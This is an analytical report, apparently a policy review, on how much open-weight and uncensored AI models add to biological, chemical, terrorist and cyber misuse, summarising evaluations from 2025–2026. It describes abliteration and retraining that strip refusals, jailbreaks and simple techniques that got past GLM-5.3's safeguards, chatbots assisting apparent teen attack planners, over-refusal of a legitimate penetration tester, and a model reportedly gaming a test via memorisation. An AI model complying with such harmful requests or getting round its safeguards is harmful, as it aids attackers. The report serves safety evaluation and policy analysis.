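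To see whether the answers added anything, Tech Against Terrorism used automated web searches to gather what a competent person could find on the same subjects in a similar time. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine of them gave accurate instructions that someone could act on.

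"At least one" is an easy standard to meet when each model answered about 90 questions, and the result depends on how good the searches were. Beating a search engine once also doesn't establish marginal uplift, which means raising a person's chance of causing harm above what it would be with the best alternative they already had. Still, the comparison is a serious attempt to answer the objection that everything a chatbot knows is already online, and most compliance tests don't include such a comparison.

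Tech Against Terrorism funded the pilot itself and offers to help developers build its list of misuses into their own testing, so it has some interest in finding gaps. Openness alone doesn't explain the pilot's ranking. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The two abliterated models and two from Mistral did worst.

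Results may differ for agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that leading models differ widely in how they behave as agents, and that the open-weight ones fared worst.

### Open models that rarely refuse, guarded models that give way

Some open-weight models are already permissive when released. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested Z.ai's unmodified GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and the model refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

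The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 30 hacking requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten other tasks, which involved building working exploits for known software flaws and had no openly malicious purpose.

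The stated purpose of a request seems to affect GLM-5.2's compliance more than the work itself does, so an attacker can get help by leaving out the reason, without removing the model's refusals. SaferAI's tasks probably didn't state a harmful purpose, since testers normally use such tasks to measure ability, and that would reconcile the two results.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai may use on its own service, and tested the American models with their public filters in place. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker would face, but it doesn't separate the effect of refusal training from that of filters. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

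Refusing isn't always the better response, since Opus 4.7 would have blocked an honest penetration tester just as it blocked SaferAI. The problem with GLM-5.2 is that nobody checks whether the user is honest or malicious. Z.ai said it had strengthened the safeguards in the next version, GLM-5.3, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

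Guarded services can also comply with harmful requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots with conversations in which a teenager appeared to be planning a violent attack. Eight of the ten assisted the user, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*. Claude refused in 68% of responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54%.

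The conversations included questions that are harmless by themselves, so even Claude's refusal rate may look worse than it is. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* quotes one refusal in which the chatbot cited "the clear pattern of your questions". The user had asked about revenge on bullies, then school stabbings, then a map of a particular school, and finally where to buy knives in the same city. A chatbot that answers the first question and refuses the last has arguably responded appropriately, though its refusal rate is lower than that of a chatbot that refuses all four.

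Meta and Microsoft said afterwards that they had made fixes, while Google and OpenAI said they had already moved to newer models. A poor score for a guarded service can therefore go out of date quickly. More determined users can also try jailbreaks. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, a testing group, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

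### When a willing answer is useless

A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to produce anything harmful, so a test that counts only refusals can overstate how often attackers succeed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* used two automated graders to check the answers of 42 models modified to remove their refusals. Depending on the model, one grader rated 48% to 89% of the answers that weren't refusals as harmful, and the other rated 16% to 76% as harmful.

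Graders like these judge whether a text looks harmful, and few can tell whether its instructions would work. CAISI acknowledges that its biology test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. A weak model that gives a long, confident and completely wrong answer about growing a pathogen will score as badly on such a test as a model that gives a correct one.

CAISI found that the best jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in GLM-5.2's answers. An attacker who jailbreaks a model may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks an uncensored model. Compliance rates don't measure this practical advantage of uncensored models.

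Compliance rates also give every request the same weight. Tech Against Terrorism makes the point in its own announcement: "A refusal rate is not a safety rating." Suppose one model answers 30 out of 100 harmful requests, all for insulting jokes, and another answers only two, both for nerve agents. The second model is far more dangerous despite its much lower compliance rate.

### What persistence adds

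Most of these tests make each request only once, but real users can try again. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a request that fails once can succeed later. If a model has a 5% chance of complying with a request on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time. But a user can also learn from each refusal and reword the request, invent a profession or split the task into innocent-looking parts. In the terrorism benchmark, a single change of wording made the difference between 17% and 42%.

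Repeated attempts should narrow the gap in compliance between guarded and permissive models. If a guarded model complies with 15% of harmful requests at the first attempt and an uncensored one complies with 80%, the guarded model's rate can rise much further. Single-attempt tests therefore probably overstate how well refusal training protects against a user who keeps trying.

They also leave out some of a guarded service's protection. A user who asks the same forbidden question twenty times gives the operator twenty chances to notice the account and close it. Someone running an ordinary open-weight model at home can try as many times as they like without anyone noticing. A long conversation can also give the model more evidence of what the user intends, as it did for the chatbot that detected the pattern of questions about the school.

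For open-weight models, removing the refusals and then letting a person keep asking comes much closer to what an attacker would do than putting a single question to an unmodified model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of this Swiss open-weight model did this before release. They tested abliterated candidates, whose refusals had been removed, over several conversations about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and judged by hand how much the answers increased the risk compared with a shallow web search. A determined attacker would search more thoroughly, so the comparison may credit the model with information that the attacker could have found anyway.

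## Marginal uplift in biological, chemical and terrorist misuse

A chatbot that explains how a pathogen grows gives a would-be attacker very little if a library book explains it equally well. For one person with one goal, marginal uplift is a subtraction:

*marginal uplift = chance of success with the permissive model − chance of success with the best alternative*

The best alternative may be a search engine, a textbook, a guarded model or an older open-weight model, whichever would serve that person best.

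The subtraction follows a framework that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask analysts to identify a threat and the people behind it, then establish the existing risk and defences. Analysts then look for evidence of how much risk open models add and how easily defences could adapt, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that the research of the time could not show how much risk open models added.

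The risk to a whole society depends on how many people attempt an attack, as well as on how much AI helps each of them. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point for ten thousand attackers would do more harm than raising it by 30 points for five.

### Ability and willingness in one example

Suppose a man needs the right answer to a technical question that nobody should help him with. The figures here are invented. A web search gets him the right answer 8% of the time. A guarded frontier model answers only 5% of such requests, and 60% of those answers are right, so his chance of getting the right answer from it is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. He can also try two uncensored models, a small one that runs on his laptop and a large one he rents from a host.

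| Source of help | Requests answered | Answers that are right | Chance of a right answer | Uplift over search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | – | – | 8% | – |
| Guarded frontier model | 5% | 60% | 3% | None |
| Small uncensored model | 90% | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| Large uncensored model | 90% | 50% | 45% | 37 points |

How much uplift a model gives depends as much on its ability as on its willingness to comply. The two uncensored models have the same compliance rate, but the small one is barely better than a search engine.

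The uplift also depends heavily on the man's best alternative. Suppose he claims to be a researcher and the guarded model now answers 40% of his requests. His chance with it rises to 24%, so it replaces web search as his best alternative. The uplift from the large uncensored model falls to 21 points, and the small one adds nothing. Weak safeguards on guarded models therefore make uncensored models look less dangerous by this measure, without making anyone safer.

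The example leaves out two important practical difficulties. A novice may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and could spend months following bad advice. Making a weapon also takes more than one right answer. If the man needed four, and had an independent 45% chance of getting each, he would get all four only about 4% of the time, and would then still have to do the physical work.

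### What novices gain at a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on biology problems relevant to biosecurity. For some problems, participants could use several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. For others, they had only the internet, with AI search features turned off. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

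Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. The researchers' headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

On many of the tests, the models alone did better than novices who used them. Some participants probably rejected good advice or didn't ask for it.

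One test showed no benefit from AI, with participants scoring 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone had received the scientific paper describing the method they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, which was finding the right literature. The test is weak evidence because a faulty set of instructions and some refusals also affected it, but the explanation fits the definition of marginal uplift, since a model adds less when people have a better alternative.

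The participants with AI used models with their ordinary safeguards, and about 90% of them gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse goes too far, because a test question about a failed experiment gives a model much less reason to refuse than a request for a weapon does. The result still suggests that guarded models already give novices a lot of help with sensitive biology, as long as the request looks like ordinary science. An uncensored model of similar ability would add less for someone who can keep his requests looking innocent.

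### What novices gain in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of advantage carries over to physical work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

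The five tasks were proxies for the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to choose their own materials and could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

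Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner, and across the later tasks more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, which would raise a 10% chance of success to 14%. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

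The records also point to possible reasons why such capable models helped so little. The models often gave the wrong genetic sequences or materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment and what healthy cells look like.

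The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. A larger trial might have found a real effect.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one process. However, it used models available in mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

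The safeguards in this trial differed from those in the screen-based study. The companies' models ran without their safety classifiers, but Hong and colleagues do not describe any removal of refusal training. Participants therefore had strong models with one layer of protection missing. This is close to what a good permissive service might offer, but it differs from an uncensored open-weight model.

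### People who already have some training

A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, so the same model may help her more than it helps a novice. In a trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates drew up plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though reviewers did not judge even the best plans fully workable. The trial took place on paper, so it did not test what trained people could do in a laboratory. That gap is much more worrying than the same gap would be for novices, who mostly failed with or without AI.

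Developers already treat people with some training as a concern. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that Anthropic based its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.8 on evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic did not think the model had reached the next threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons. These judgements are about the model's capabilities, and the public version has filters intended to prevent such help.

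The five worrying cases of biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 also involved trained people. Gounder (2026) describes them in *Anthropic report* as scientists whose research could have supported the development of biological weapons, though that does not establish that any of them wanted a weapon. Scientists can already draw on colleagues, journals and experience, so a model has to be more capable to help them than to help a novice.

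### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

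The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further on biology problems, with a web browser to help it find answers.

The released version scored zero on one test of written answers about biological threats because it refused every question. After retraining, it outscored human experts, who scored about 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed all of that knowledge. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

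Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, without refusals. The retrained gpt-oss was one point ahead on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and behind on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models were about level on average. Gaps this small mean little. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model, apparently on the same test where the retrained version was one point ahead. The results probably differ because the 1.2-point figure refers to a different version.

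OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers judged the retrained gpt-oss to be below that level too.

The comparison with other open-weight models matters more for marginal uplift, because an attacker could already download those models. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest by a small margin. It beat DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by about three to five points on the SecureBio tests when both could search the web. On most of OpenAI's own tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add little to what open models could already do in biology.

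OpenAI retrained only its own model, gpt-oss, so the comparison was not equal. The same retraining would probably have improved DeepSeek R1 and the others too, so the true advantage of gpt-oss was probably smaller than it looked. This supports OpenAI's decision to release the model. It also means the models already available were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Their biology dataset was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. The study also had no human participants, and the laboratory trial shows that high test scores do not establish that a novice could use the answers.

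### When the alternative keeps improving

OpenAI's comparison has a weakness that better testing would not fix, because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose ten models are released in turn, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by three percentage points over the one before. Each increase is small, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

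Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a guarded model, because it is easy to train further after release. Filtering the training data only partly solves this problem, since an attacker with suitable text can restore the missing knowledge.

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model OpenAI released six months earlier. On difficult science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, against 79% for GPT-5.5 and 79.5% for Opus 4.8. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks in SaferAI's tests.

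OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology in July 2025. GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of a model released five months later. General ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, but it would be surprising if the best open models of late 2026 were still well below the level at which OpenAI first became concerned.

Nobody has directly measured how much a model without refusals helps a person. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues studied people using closed models. Wallace and colleagues removed a model's refusals but did not test it with people, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training in place. Together, the results suggest that a strong uncensored model would help a novice substantially with reading, planning and choosing between methods, and much less with laboratory work. It would help most, compared with a guarded model, on openly dangerous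 questions, which a guarded model is most likely to refuse.

Most of this research concerns biology. For chemical weapons, the evidence comes more from compliance tests, such as Tech Against Terrorism's comparison of models' answers with web searches. Chemistry also involves physical work that a chatbot cannot do, so uplift may be uneven there too, but the biology figures may not apply.

### Would terrorists use it?

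Chemical and biological attacks are rare in terrorism, partly because the weapons are hard to make and use. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. It can help them write propaganda, translate it and research targets faster, but they could already do all of these things without it.

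They argue that terrorists usually choose attack tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to obtain. Politicians in the 2000s worried about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but many terrorists used knives and vehicles. Al-Qaeda spent significant resources on chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious operational capability.

Al-Qaeda's failure is good evidence that money and intent are not enough, but its relevance to AI depends on why the programme failed. If the group mainly lacked scientific advice, a capable model could supply some of it, but better advice would help less if the group could not produce or deliver the weapons. Glazzard and colleagues think attackers would still need considerable skill as well as knowledge, which fits the results of the laboratory trial.

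They also worry that exaggerating the threat can divert money and attention from likelier attacks and frighten governments into bad decisions. Their example is the claim that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction, which helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Past false alarms are a reason to distrust confident predictions of catastrophe, but they are a poor guide to the risks of a tool that has improved this much in a single year.

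Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of this reasoning about terrorists' habits but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if they favour cheap, simple and adaptable tools, an uncensored model on a private computer suits them well. It needs no account, and no company can read the conversation or withdraw access. Glazzard and colleagues themselves suggest that terrorists may have made limited use of AI partly because they fear surveillance, a fear that a private model would remove.

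Hadley's argument is strongest for small models. A terrorist who wants one of the most capable models usually has to rent it from a host, and so loses some of the privacy that made the model attractive. Hadley regards size as a logistical barrier that disappears once somebody hosts a model stripped of its safeguards for anyone with an account. Abliteration.ai has sold access to an uncensored GLM-5.3 since August 2026, so the barrier is already low for a customer willing to trust the company.

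Hadley also argues that technical instructions are only part of the danger. Over a long conversation, a model can calm someone's doubts, help him justify a target and take his plan seriously. Each reply may have little effect, but he thinks the effects add up, especially for isolated people who radicalise themselves. In the invented example, the small uncensored model added one point because most of its answers were wrong, but even a model that knows no chemistry can encourage someone.

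Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, after he had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Glazzard and colleagues mention the case but doubt that technology often causes radicalisation, which they describe as a messy social process. People also resist persuasion more than alarming forecasts tend to imply. The case shows that a would-be attacker may confide in a chatbot, but it does not show whether Chail would have gone to the castle without it.

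How much a chatbot's encouragement adds also depends on what encouragement a person could get elsewhere. It may add little for someone whose violent friends online already urge him on, but could add more for someone with nobody to talk to. The biology trials did not try to measure this, and an ethical experiment would be very hard to design. Investigators could learn something from seized conversations, particularly if they compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not.

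Other analysts fall between the two positions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the likelier ones only moderately worse. They add that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects. These views are compatible with most of what Glazzard and colleagues say about terrorists today, and with Hadley's concern about where a long series of small improvements could lead.

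The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible possibility. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one might happen, including how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute.

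## Marginal uplift in cyberattacks

A cyberattack consists of code and commands, both of which a language model can write. It requires nothing like the laboratory work that most novices failed at in the biology trial. With the right tools connected, the model can also run the code, check the result and try again, so a novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can leave much of the checking to the model.

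Attackers also have better alternatives to open-weight models in cybercrime than in biology. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a criminal economy with marketplaces for cyber-weapons and brokers who sell access to victims' networks. A criminal can also try a guarded model, with a stolen account if necessary. An open-weight model gives the criminal uplift only if it is more useful than all of these alternatives. That depends partly on the capability lag, the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

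### What the hacking tests measure

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. A grading program runs whatever the model submits and awards up to 16 points, depending on how much control the exploit gains. It gives no points for a plausible description of an attack. The top result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose.

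CAISI also uses 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. Each puzzle is self-contained, whereas a real attack has many steps that depend on one another.

Evaluators test longer attacks on a cyber range, a simulated network with weaknesses built in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in.

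CAISI combines a model's results from several tests into one rating. A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-rated model has a 50% chance, the higher-rated one has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

### Three open releases in one summer

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at the time for hacking, and about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The strongest closed models were still well ahead. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the capture-the-flag puzzles, compared with 66% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

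AISI reached a similar result with 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could do to those for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, but on the cyber range it only got as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

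Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3 in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven.

The biggest jump came with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published at the end of August after a two-week delay. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, attributes all of the improvement to post-training, the stage after the main training run, because the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2. It calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than Z.ai had expected. However, Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled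 environments, so the result was less accidental than that description suggests.

If two months and some further training can improve a model this much, other groups with the weights and enough computing power could try to improve it again. Testing the released version is therefore only a starting point for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly missed GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. In the institute's first run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The institute then noticed that GLM-5.3 had not called the grading program in 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings that control how the model uses its own reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). A poor result can mean that the testers set the model up badly, and an attacker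 can keep changing the settings until the model works.

The table shows the percentage of ExploitBench points each model earned. The testers used different settings, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Model | Weights | CAISI, July | UK AISI and CAISI, July | Japan's institute, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 24% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 32% | – |
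| GLM-5.3 | Open | – | – | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | – | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | – | – |

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and also found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The model scored about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

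These averages include partial credit, which makes GLM-5.3 look almost level with Mythos Preview. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 had achieved it on none in July, and the leading American models on about 20. GLM-5.3 had therefore passed an important threshold, though it probably still achieved arbitrary code execution much less often than the best closed models.

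Anthropic found a smaller gap between the two models. Fasano and colleagues counted 50 working exploits from GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 from Mythos Preview (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it benefits if customers and governments think GLM-5.3 is dangerous. OpenAI has the same interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai has an interest in looking capable. But two government institutes that don't sell models also found a large improvement, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on any company's claims.

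Irregular, an AI security company, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose its own route through a simulated network and recover when an approach failed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it refused none of the tasks. It completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but never completed the other ten.

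### A lag of about half a year

AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking through most of 2025. By July 2026, the lag had shrunk to four to seven months. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on the short tasks and Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier, on the range. AISI puts less weight on the seven-month figure because it has only a few ranges.

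GLM-5.3 did not clearly shorten the lag further, because closed models had also improved. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also describes it as still behind the leading models.

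Anthropic's exploit count implies a lag of four to five months, since Mythos Preview dates from April. That count covers only one skill, the one where Z.ai reports the largest gains. A lag of about half a year is a fair summary, and the evidence that it narrowed is stronger than the evidence that it closed in 2026.

Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. If open models stay six months behind, attackers will be able to download similarly capable models six months later. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

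The lag also compares models' capabilities without accounting for how much of that capability a criminal can use. CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off, but people who use the public versions face those safeguards. An open model can therefore be months behind and still be the best tool a criminal can get.

By that reasoning, GLM-5.3 probably added much more than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, a closed model that anyone could already use, although Anthropic trained it to refuse malicious requests and monitored it for misuse. An attacker who switched from Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 gained privacy, the ability to remove refusals and a model nobody could withdraw, but little extra skill. GLM-5.3 beat the newer Opus 4.8 in the Japanese test, and the closed models that are clearly better than GLM-5.3 come with filters or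 vetting.

GLM-5.3 has safeguards too, but attackers who run the model themselves can remove them. Fasano and colleagues usually got past the safeguards without removing them, using simple techniques that all failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

### How far the tests resemble real attacks

A model that breaks into a test network won't necessarily get through a real one. The test network The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone gives it initial access.

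ExploitBench has similar limits because it tests V8 on its own. In a real browser, an exploit that takes control of V8 would still have to get past other protections, including a sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer.

The models' training data may also have included some of the answers, since all 41 flaws and many analyses of them are public. Irregular examined this problem in a separate test that hid new flaws in existing open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, GLM-5.3 had reconstructed the original code from memory, which could help it identify what had changed. This sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found.

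Memory could also have raised GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on this test. Memory would help much less with finding flaws that nobody has found before. Closed models rely on memory too, so this casts more doubt on how well any of these models would find new flaws than on the comparison between them.

However, known flaws are also a serious danger. When a software company publishes a patch, customers can take weeks to install it. Until they do, an attacker has both the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it, which is much the same starting point as a model has in ExploitBench. A model that quickly turns patches into exploits gives those customers less time to protect themselves.

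GLM-5.3 also develops exploits cheaply. The Japanese institute spent an estimated $679 to run it on all 41 flaws, or about $97 for each flaw on which it achieved arbitrary code execution. The full run took about 74 hours. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the first stage of an exploit, but cost about half as much ($3.70 against $7.26) because its tokens are cheaper.

Open-weight models can make attack attempts much cheaper. AISI estimates that a full run on its cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal with $10,000 could pay for about 117 runs with Opus, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, so many of its runs would be wasted, but that matters less to someone who can afford thousands.

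The low cost particularly suits criminals who don't need a particular victim. A ransomware gang that fails at one company can try the next, whereas a spy who wants one ministry's files may get only a few attempts before someone notices. In a hypothetical case, a gang attacks 100 companies a month by hand and gets into 2% of them. If a model lets it attack 1,000 companies but succeeds only half as often, the gang goes from two victims a month to ten. The public is worse off, but the uplift formula for a single attempt would show no uplift, because the chance of success against any one company has fallen.

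### What attackers did next

In June, before GLM-5.3, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that some security researchers worried GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking much cheaper. Saxe went further and argued that GLM-5.2 was a more urgent problem than Mythos. On this view, most criminal groups aren't held up by any one difficult task, so a model that is good at many tasks could change their work more than a brilliant one they can't access. A few people could each supervise a team of AI agents that break into networks, stay hidden and spread.

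Saxe notes that Anthropic had already caught people running campaigns of this kind on Claude, so the ability was not entirely new in June. With a privately run model, attackers gained the chance to do the same thing without a company watching, which mainly helps those the company would otherwise have caught.

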